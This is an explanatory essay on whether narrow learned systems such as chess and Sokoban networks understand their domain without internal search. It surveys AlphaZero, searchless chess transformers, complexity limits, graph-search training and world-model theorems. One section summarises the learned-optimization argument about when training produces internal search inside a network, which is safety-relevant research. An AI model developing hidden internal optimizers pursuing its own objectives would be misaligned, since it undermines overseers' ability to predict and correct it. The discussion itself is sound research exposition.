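# Do Narrow Learned Systems Understand Their Domain Deeply Without Internal Search?

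## What the question means: narrow systems, search and understanding

A narrow learned system is a neural network trained for one task or domain, such as chess, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or protein structure prediction. Game programs have traditionally reached expert strength through search, which means generating possible continuations, evaluating where each one leads and choosing the most promising. Some narrow learned systems now play at expert level without a separate search program. People often treat two questions about these systems as one. The first is whether their skill amounts to an understanding of the domain, one that would survive a change of rules or carry over to another task. The second is whether that kind of understanding requires search somewhere.

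Chess offers a well-documented case. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer (the type of network also used in large language models) to estimate how likely a legal move is to win from a given position. Ordinary code runs each legal move through the network once and plays the one with the highest estimate. This procedure does not examine the opponent's replies. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against human players in fast games on the website Lichess.

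Here, "one pass per move" means that the network runs once for each legal move, or about thirty times in a typical position. When the five best moves all score above 99%, Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, checks the position and may choose among them, because the network alone tends to play without making progress in won games. A stricter example is the policy network of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, which processes the position once and outputs a probability for every move. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, this policy network finished within seven points of their network.

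Those points are Elo ratings. The system predicts the score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, from the difference between their ratings:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player with a 200-point rating lead is expected to score about 0.76 per game, and one with a 400-point lead about 0.91. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would not change any prediction within it. Ratings from pools that seldom play each other are therefore not comparable. On Lichess, the same chess network was rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots.

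### AlphaZero's training loop

Leela Chess Zero builds on AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write its network as a single function:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives each move a probability, and a network with this kind of output is a policy network. The number $v$ estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and a network that outputs such an estimate is a value network. AlphaZero's network outputs both $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$.

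During play the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a long series of simulated continuations, instead of simply taking the most probable move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a tree of moves and replies. At every step it favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to high values so far and that earlier simulations have seldom visited. The program then counts how often the simulations chose each move available in the current position. The shares of visits form a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, from which the program takes its move.

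Training uses these searches as lessons. Once a game has ended with result $z$, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so as to lower the following loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, and the last term discourages large weights. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a hundred simulations visit them 20, 70 and 10 times. The middle term is about 1.18. It would have been about 0.80 if the network had given 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. So the network guides the search, the search results train the network, and the next search starts from better first guesses.

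Most of the hardware was used for search. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips to generate games and 64 chips of a newer generation to train the networks. They trained a separate network for each type of game, so the one that plays chess was never trained on Go. The algorithm is general, but each network it produces is a narrow learned system.

### Four places where search can occur

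Whether AlphaZero's policy network plays "without search" when MCTS is switched off depends on where one looks for the search. Search may have produced the training data. An external program may carry it out at test time, when the finished system is in use. The network may have learned to search internally, in the computation between input and output. A language model may also search in written-out reasoning, generating intermediate steps as text and trying one line, dropping it and trying another before it commits to an answer.

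| System | In the training data | In an external program at test time | Inside the weights | In written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network of Ruoss and colleagues | Yes, by Stockfish | No, except in won positions | Open question | None |
| AlphaZero at full strength | Yes, by MCTS | Yes, by MCTS | Open question | None |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | Yes, by MCTS | No | Open question | None |
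| Language model that writes out its reasoning | Depends on the data | Usually none | Open question | Possible |

Ruoss and colleagues state that their network does without search only at test time. Stockfish labeled the training data by searching for 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion pairs of position and move, which comes to nearly 8,900 days of computing on a single processor. A result like this bears on whether a strong player needs to search during a game, but not on whether a player could reach that strength without any search in its training.

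A language model produces each fragment of text in one pass, but every fragment becomes input to the next pass, so a long answer can contain a written-out search that no single pass could. Any claim about what "the model" does without search therefore depends on whether "the model" means one pass or the whole answer.

### Having a plan without having searched

The "inside the weights" column is the hard one to fill in, because the program code doesn't show the answer. It requires definitions that an experimenter can apply to activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it runs. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives three such definitions.

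A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if two conditions hold. First, a simple model, such as a logistic regression, can predict the system's later actions with sufficient accuracy from the network's present internal state, given the situations that will arise. Second, when an experimenter alters that internal state so that the simple model predicts a different plan, the system's later actions change to match. The second condition matters because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior.

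Search is a decision process that generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The evaluation may be rough, but the system must contain competing plans and a way of choosing between them.

A maze of five squares shows how a system can have a causally represented plan without search. The entrance, A, leads only to a junction, B. From B, one way leads to C, a dead end, and the other to D, which opens onto the exit, E. A search program tries the route A–B–C, finds that it fails, tries A–B–D–E, finds that it succeeds, and selects it. Another program closes dead ends. It shuts any square that has a single opening and is neither entrance nor exit, repeats this until there are no more to shut, and then draws an arrow on each remaining square along the path. In this maze it shuts C and draws arrows through B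 and D to the exit.

Those arrows are a causally represented plan. An observer can read every future step from them, and if someone reopens C and turns the arrow on B to the left, the walker will go into the dead end. But the program never held two routes at once or gave a route a value, so by Taufeeque and colleagues' definition it has not searched.

The two programs behave differently only when the maze has a loop, so tests on mazes without loops can't distinguish them. Adding a square F that joins C to the exit creates two ways out, one of three moves and one of four. The search program counts the moves and takes the shorter route. The other program finds no dead end to close and has no way to choose between the routes. The distinction also matters for real networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in their Sokoban player but no mechanism for comparing plans,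 though they say they have low confidence in the negative finding.

### Understanding as something to test

The maze is a small example of an old problem: good behaviour can come from very different kinds of machinery. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine built to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which the machine's side makes sense. At each turn, the machine finds the conversation so far in the list, picks one of the recorded continuations at random and types the next sentence from it. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

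He also has a chess version, in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones looks brilliant in both games but may know almost nothing about chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine is disqualified by a fault in its linguistic behaviour, not by its inner processes. If that is right, a sufficiently thorough test of behaviour would be enough to tell whether a system is intelligent.

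A chess network cannot be a plain lookup table, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The comparison with Jones is more uncomfortable, because the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned only from Stockfish's evaluations. Still, Jones has a grandmaster's answer to each position he faces, while the network has to produce estimates for positions that Stockfish never labelled. Block himself allows that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own. He leaves open how general a mechanism has to be, but this can be tested.

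In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish model-based accounts, which define understanding as having the right internal representations or algorithms, from ability-based accounts, which define it as what a system can do. They compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up recorded measurements and scores 83% on a test. The other computes half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time, ignores air resistance and scores 76%. A scientist who equates understanding with test scores must rank the lookup table higher. A model-based account ranks the formula higher because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also rank the formula higher if the test includes times that are missing from the table.

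Neither account is reliable on its own. Chen and colleagues point out that a correct internal representation matters little if it has no effect on behaviour, and that good performance can reflect a system fitted to its benchmark. They decline to choose between the accounts and ask anyone who claims that a system understands something to name the system precisely. In AlphaZero's case, the network alone and the network with its search program are two systems, and one might understand chess better than the other.

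Both accounts allow for degrees. A model is deeper if it contains more basic principles, in the way that Newton's laws yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion as a consequence. An ability is deeper if it extends to a wider range of conditions. "Deep, transferable understanding" then comes down to four marks, each open to experiment:

- Correct behaviour under changed conditions. A chess player with this mark copes when a rule changes or when an opponent plays in a way that no training game resembled.
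- Correct handling of new combinations of known parts. A player who has met a pinned piece and a pawn about to promote, but never both together, should manage the position that contains both.
- An internal state that matches the domain. The network's activations should encode where the pieces stand and how moves change this, and altering the encoding should alter the choice of move accordingly.
- Use in a different task. What the network learned in choosing moves should help it with something else, such as a related game.

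Of the four marks, the internal state is model-based and the other three are abilities. A system may show some and lack others. None of them requires search, because making search part of the definition of understanding would settle in advance how the two are related.

### Three positions on depth and search

One position is that deep understanding requires search at test time. On this view, a trained network gives fixed responses, and a really new problem requires generating and checking candidate solutions on the spot. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzle benchmarks, is a prominent advocate of a version based on program synthesis, in which the system builds a small program for each new problem and tests it against the given examples. Game-playing programs up to the late 2010s supported the general idea, since those that overtook the best humans at chess and Go all used search.

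But some ways of working on a new problem look little like tree search. The forum post *Reasoning is not search* analyses a combination from one of its writer's chess games and describes the thinking behind it as mostly applying constraints. The attack had to come before a certain defence, which ruled out most rook moves, and further constraints left few moves to try. This is weak evidence because it is one game, recalled by the player. A commenter also objected that an efficient search that knew which moves to try first would produce just as small a tree. The example does show that "solving it on the spot" and "comparing many futures" are different claims, and the view under discussion needs only the first.

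The amortised-planning position holds that learning can compress the results of search into weights. The search is amortised in the sense that it is run once, to label the training data, and the trained network then quickly approximates what the slow search would have concluded. Ruoss and colleagues take their results to support a view of large transformers as "a powerful technique for general algorithm approximation". They also report that perfect distillation of the chess engine Stockfish remains out of reach, and they do not know whether larger networks would close the gap. The position's obvious weak point is that Stockfish's evaluations assume the ordinary rules of chess, and nothing in the training method guarantees that what the network learns from them will hold under other rules.

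According to the learned-search position, training will produce search inside the network when search improves performance. The position's main text is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented within it. Like Block, Hubinger and colleagues judge a system by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under their definition, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

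Their argument treats good performance as something that takes a certain amount of selection, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training can do the selecting in advance, or the trained network can do it case by case. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of its own selecting in each situation costs $f(x)$ of them, and the remainder must stretch over all $N$ situations. The best choice of $x$ is then:

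$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of internal search takes 10 bits of training. With 5 kinds of situation, a network that does no searching gets 200 bits of tuning for each, while one that puts everything into search gets 100. With 20 kinds, the tuned network gets 50 bits for each and the searching network still gets 100. With these numbers, search gives more bits per situation when there are more than 10 kinds.

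Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that situations have nothing in common. Chess positions share a great deal, so a heuristic learned in one may work in thousands of others, and the effective $N$ may be far smaller than the number of positions. They also argue that training that favours short descriptions might produce search, because a general procedure for finding routes takes less space to write down than the turn-by-turn route through one long maze. Other pressures work against search. A penalty on running time favours ready-made heuristics, and training by small improvements may never reach an algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. Networks that carry information from one step to the next have more time to compute, so they are more likely to learn search.

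They predicted that if an ordinary reinforcement-trained network could play chess well, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search". Networks that play well without external search have since appeared. This meets the condition, or nearly does, since the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's labels rather than from reward. Playing strength does not show whether these networks search internally, because a learned search and a good compression of another program's search can produce the same moves.

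A network that relies on compressed results should get worse as positions grow less like those in its training data, whereas one that searches internally could work out a new position afresh. But an internal search would have to rely on whatever rules the network had learned, while AlphaZero's external search applies the true rules of the game at every step. After a rule change, the internal search might still look ahead competently, but it would follow the old rules.

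## What theory says a network can do without search

### A fixed number of steps

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from all parts of the input at once and passes its output to the next, so a network with 20 layers performs 20 rounds of computation on every input, however hard the input is. A search program can keep computing for as long as its time budget allows.

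As a puzzle grows, a fixed number of rounds of computation eventually becomes too few to solve it. Complexity theorists study this by generalising games to boards of any size. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle (as its square or cube, say). Researchers generally believe that the hardest such problems take exponentially many steps. Chess on an *n* × *n* board provably takes exponential time under rules that let a game go on indefinitely. A network of fixed depth and manageable width is therefore unlikely to play either game perfectly on every board.

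This has little bearing on strong play at ordinary chess. The theory concerns what happens as boards grow, but the ordinary board is fixed at 64 squares. It has finitely many positions, so a table could in principle list a perfect move for each, and a lookup would take very few steps. The table would be impossibly large, but the theory doesn't rule out a network of practical size that comes close to it in most positions. The theory also concerns the worst case, so it requires the exact answer in every position, however contrived, which no grandmaster can give.

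Comparing transformers with circuits gives a sharper limit. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines this class as the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input and the number of gates in sequence stays bounded. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that such circuits can multiply, divide and sort. They probably cannot follow a simple machine through a long series of changes of state, or decide whether a route leads from one node to another in a directed graph, a network of nodes joined by one-way links. The proof that they cannot assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than certain classes that contain it, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

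Written-out reasoning lifts the limit by adding further passes through the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it adds for an input of length *n*:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | Slightly more at most, and probably still not whether a route exists in a directed graph |
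| In proportion to *n* | Any machine with a fixed number of states |
| In proportion to *n*² | Whether a route exists in a directed graph |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, and writes one token (a word or fragment of text) for each step of the machine. With no limit on the written steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A polynomial number of steps is not enough to play generalised chess perfectly. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between parts of its input. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

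### Sixteen pointers in four rounds

A network with six layers is not necessarily limited to looking six moves ahead, as the example of following a chain of pointers shows.

Suppose that each of 100 numbered cards carries the number of another card. The task is to start at card 7 and follow the pointers 16 times. Someone who turns over one card at a time needs 16 steps, and each has to wait for the one before. The alternative is to update all the cards together. In the first round, every card replaces its number with the number on the card it points to, so that it now points two steps ahead. The second round applies the same operation to the new numbers, and every card points four steps ahead. After the third round the pointers span eight steps, and after the fourth they span sixteen. If $f$ is the original map from card to card, each round composes the current map with itself:

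$$f \;\to\; f^2 \;\to\; f^4 \;\to\; f^8 \;\to\; f^{16}$$

The second method uses 400 lookups instead of 16 but takes only four rounds. Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so ten rounds would cover 1,024. The method goes from step 8 after three rounds to step 16 after four, without following the chain one step at a time or visiting step 9.

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which a transformer makes a series of hops through a string of letters. Each hop finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string *baebcabebdea*, one hop from the final *a* leads to *b*, and a second leads to *c*. They proved by construction that a transformer can make $k$ hops with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, which gives six layers for 16 hops. To test whether transformers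 learn to do this, they trained networks with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. The four-layer network handled up to 4 hops, the five-layer network up to 8 and the six-layer network up to 16, which matches the formula. The attention patterns in the trained networks resembled the intermediate results of the construction.

Other designs lack this shortcut. A recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, needs at least $k$ layers for $k$ hops unless it is very wide. Under the same condition, a one-layer transformer that writes out its reasoning needs at least $k$ written tokens. A deep network can therefore do in a few rounds what a shallow one has to write out hop by hop.

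The cards show the whole map at once, but a chess network receives only a single position, and the positions that could follow it are far too numerous to list and update together. The card example shows that a computation can look far ahead without going move by move, but it does not give a fast method for chess.

### Training networks to search graphs

In a graph, unlike a chain, a node can have several outgoing links, most of which may not lead to a given goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs without loops. The network received the list of links, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a route from the start to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by "lookahead", roughly the number of steps one has to explore from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

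Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. Graphs drawn at random usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of five, which its training data occasionally contained. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated "balanced" graphs, in which every lookahead was equally common and rules of thumb didn't help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 nodes each, answered almost perfectly on every type of graph they tried. When they capped the training lookahead at 12, the network could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher.

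To find out how the network did it, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention links and recorded which changes weakened its answer. In almost all examples they found the card procedure, with sets in place of single pointers. For each node the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets, which can double the distance covered. They found no such procedure when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network. The trained network had more layers than its training graphs required, so it often merged smaller sets than it could have. They give this as the reason it failed beyond 14.

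They call the procedure search, but it does not meet the narrower definition of Taufeeque and colleagues, because it finds where each node leads without assigning a value to any route.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points at each graph size, and the share that learned the task shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not consistently need less training to learn the task. Lack of depth is an unlikely explanation, because sets whose reach doubles at each of eight layers could in theory span 256 steps, so the procedure fits in the network but training often fails to find it.

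Writing out the steps helped less than the complexity results might suggest. In one version, the network continued a written depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up. A three-layer network could learn this on every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall. All the networks were small, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger networks or a curriculum that starts with easy graphs might do better.

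Later work suggests that what a network learns depends on whether its training data suits its depth. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler question of whether two nodes are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can answer it on graphs whose diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between connected nodes) is at most $3^L$, or 27 for three layers. Training graphs within that limit push the network towards the exact procedure, while graphs beyond it push the network towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each node has. Standard transformers also learned the exact procedure when the training graphs were kept within the limit. A network that relies on a shortcut may therefore have had unsuitable training data, so its failure is weak evidence about what its design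 can do. It isn't clear that restricting the training graphs in this way would fix the failures Saparov and colleagues reported, because their networks seem to have had more depth than they needed.

### A shortcut in next-token training

The training method can also prevent a network from learning to look ahead. Language models learn from finished texts through teacher forcing, a method in which the model predicts each token from the true text before it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a small planning task designed to show how this can fail.

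The graph is shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central node, and the goal is the tip of one arm. The model reads the shuffled list of links, the centre and the goal, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step out of the centre involves a choice. An easy way to get it right is to start at the goal and trace the single route back.

Teacher forcing makes most of the answer too easy to predict. Once the model has seen the true path up to some node on an arm, it can find the next node by following the one link that leads outward, without considering the goal. The model soon learns to do this perfectly, and then it can learn about planning only from the first step. Getting that step right takes several correct operations, and a single mistake in any of them leaves the model no more accurate than guessing. If each of five operations had ten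 possible forms, only one of the 100,000 combinations would do better than a guess.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. In nearly all cases the models fitted the training data perfectly and did no better than guessing on the test. The failure appeared in transformers and in Mamba, a recurrent design. For GPT-2 Large, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, the share of correct paths was as follows:

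| Graph (arm length counts the centre) | Random guess | Standard training | Path written backwards | Whole path predicted without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

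A direct test confirmed that the models used the shortcut. When placed on a randomly chosen arm, a model followed it to the tip in more than 95% of cases, whether or not the goal was there. The test failed only on graphs with 20 arms, which the models struggled to fit at all.

The last two columns of the table show two remedies. One is to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, which removes the difficult choice. The other keeps the original order but replaces the true path in the model's input with meaningless placeholders, so the model has nothing to copy and must work out the whole path before it writes the first node. GPT-2 Large could do this on several graphs, and its accuracy rose first on the nodes near the goal, which suggests that it learned to trace the path backwards internally. The method failed completely on the harder graphs and with most of the smaller models.

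*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, a reply from later in 2024, treats the explanation as a hypothesis and stresses that the placeholder method did not work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that a wrong first step can lead to a series of further errors. Such errors are an unlikely cause here, because Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models given the correct first node completed the path almost without error, even on arms of 40 nodes.

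In their graph-search experiments, Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on star-shaped graphs, asking it to predict only the next node, the step where GPT-2 Large had failed. Their network did reasonably well even on balanced graphs. It had seen hundreds of millions of examples instead of 200,000, and its stars varied in size, so easy cases were mixed with hard ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed for such a result. They note that the task repeats one operation, so a parallel procedure might make it learnable, and they did not test very large models. Their experiment suggests that next-token training can be a very inefficient way to learn to plan, but it doesn't prove that such training can never succeed.

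### When an agent must contain a world model

A different kind of theorem starts from what an agent can do and derives what it must have learned. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal along with the state of its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities, or how likely each action is to turn one state into another.

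They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent sees the full state and has at least two actions, and that every state can be reached from every other. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the depth, $n$. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success has to satisfy a regret bound, a limit on how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

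$$P(\text{success}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, P(\text{success of the best possible agent})$$

An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ therefore succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one could. For any $n$ above 1, an observer who only poses goals and watches the agent's choices can then work out each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Long goals require accurate knowledge of transition probabilities, even for an agent that often fails. For a transition with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error in the probability recovered from the agent is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. For an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, the maximum error at depth 1,001 is still only about 0.07.

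The proof infers a probability from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose that pressing a button in a certain room opens a door 30% of the time. The observer asks the agent to go to the room and press the button 99 times, and lets it choose whether to aim for at most $r$ openings or more than $r$. A competent agent aims for more than $r$ when $r$ is small and at most $r$ when $r$ is large. The best agent switches when $r$ reaches about 30, the median number of openings. Its actions reveal which goal it has chosen, so the observer can find the switching point by varying $r$ and estimate the probability from it. A less competent agent may switch somewhat early or late, which causes the error in the estimate.

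Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the regret bound. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Agents with only immediate goals are exempt. An agent that has to reach its goal with its next action only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the odds are 60% against 40% or 99% against 1%, so Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could recover the probabilities from its behaviour.

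Narrow learned systems can also fall outside the theorem because their goal is fixed. A chess network plays towards a distant goal, but an observer can't give it other goals, such as losing a rook on purpose or bringing its king to a chosen corner. The theorem therefore neither guarantees that such a network has a world model nor rules one out.

Even where the theorem applies, a world model does not imply search. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A planner could work out the best action for every state at every stage of every goal up to depth $n$ and store the answers in a table. An agent that reads its actions from this table would meet the regret bound. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, even though the agent never simulates a future or compares two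 plans. The planner did the searching when it filled in the table, much as Stockfish did its searching before Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network.

The theorem also covers new goals in an unchanged environment, which demands less of an agent than coping with changed rules. Richens and colleagues combine it with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge. For example, if two gauges on a machine always move together, an agent can reach any goal that involves them without knowing whether the first drives the second or the reverse, until someone disconnects one of them.

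## Taking the search away: the same networks with and without it

In AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, the network and the search program are separate, so a researcher can switch the search off, let the network choose moves alone and measure how much weaker the program plays. Ruoss and colleagues did this with both programs and compared the results with their own network, which never had a search program.

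### Learning chess from an engine's verdicts

The training data for that network came from 10 million games on Lichess, which contain about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in each position, about 29 moves on average. Ruoss and colleagues published the positions and evaluations as a dataset called ChessBench.

Chess engines usually express an evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts a score of $c$ centipawns into a chance of winning:

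$$\text{win}\% = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn gives 59%, and three pawns give 75%. The network learned to predict this percentage from a position and a move. Its output divides the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and gives each bin a probability. The score of a move is the average over the bins, weighted by these probabilities. If $z_k$ is the percentage that bin $k$ stands for, the program plays

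$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \text{legal moves}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{128} z_k \, P_\theta(z_k \mid s, a)$$

Most of the test positions were new to the network. About 15% of the positions in a separate set of test games also occur in the training data, but these are mostly early opening positions. A second test used 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions with a known winning sequence. Only 1.3% of their starting positions occur in the training data. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. The version with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of the puzzles, and the one with 270 million solved 95.4%.

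### How many points the search is worth

Ruoss and colleagues then ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. The ratings below have margins of error of 15 to 25 points.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M network | Scores each legal move once | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network | One pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | Scores the position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
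| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | One pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | Scores the position after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for labelling | Searches 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela with 400 simulations is 566 Elo points stronger than its policy network alone. By the Elo formula, the searching version would score about 96% in a match between the two. AlphaZero gains 693 points from search, which corresponds to a score of about 98% against its version without search. The 270M network is 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data and would score about 9% against it.

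A search's strength also depends on how its time is divided among moves. The version of Stockfish used for labelling gave every legal move the same 50 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds in total for a typical position. When Stockfish had 1.5 seconds for the whole position and no fixed share for each move, it was rated 2935, which is 224 points higher.

Better networks have not made search redundant. Leela's value network alone comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, yet adding search to Leela's network brings another 440 points. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer transformer for Leela that takes the 64 squares as its input tokens. It added more than 100 points to the engine with search, and configurations that used it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Its policy network alone is rated 2374. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training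 Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 list that rates Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, but those ratings come from a different pool.

Search helps much less in predicting human players' moves. In Monroe and colleagues' comparison on Lichess games, an earlier program, Allie, predicted 55.7% of the moves without search and 55.9% with it. A Chessformer network less than a quarter of Allie's size predicted 57.1% without search.

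### What "without search" still includes

Some of these players still compare moves during the game, apart from the search used to produce their training data. The 270M network's way of choosing a move meets Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search if a single move counts as a plan, though it looks only one move ahead. A value network on its own has to play similarly because it can only evaluate positions. The program tries each legal move on a copy of the board and chooses the one leading to the position that the network rates worst for the opponent.

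AlphaZero's value network is 215 points stronger than its policy network, and Leela's is 126 points stronger. Some of that advantage may come from comparing moves one by one, though the two outputs also learn from different targets. Play at this level doesn't require such a comparison, since Leela's policy network matches the 270M network without it.

The 270M network also relies on ordinary code to handle draws by repetition. Its input is only the current position, which doesn't show whether the same position has occurred before. The code checks whether a move would repeat a position for the third time and, if so, sets that move's score to 50%.

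### One network, two ratings

The 270M network's rating of 2895 against humans is almost 600 points higher than its tournament rating of 2299. The tournament could measure only differences between programs, so Ruoss and colleagues fixed the scale by setting this network to its Lichess rating against bots. The tournament therefore doesn't independently confirm the 2299 rating.

They offer three possible explanations for the gap between the network's ratings against humans and against bots. The first is that humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network is poor at finishing won games. Its training labels gave every forced mate a value of 100%, so it rates a mate in three no higher than a mate in five. It also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any. The second explanation is that humans and bots rarely play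 each other on Lichess, so their ratings may have drifted apart. The third comes from a National Master who reviewed the games and found occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than humans.

Ruoss and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. If ratings in the two pools are no longer comparable, we can't infer anything about chess skill from the gap. But if bots punish mistakes that humans miss, the rating against humans overstates the network's strength.

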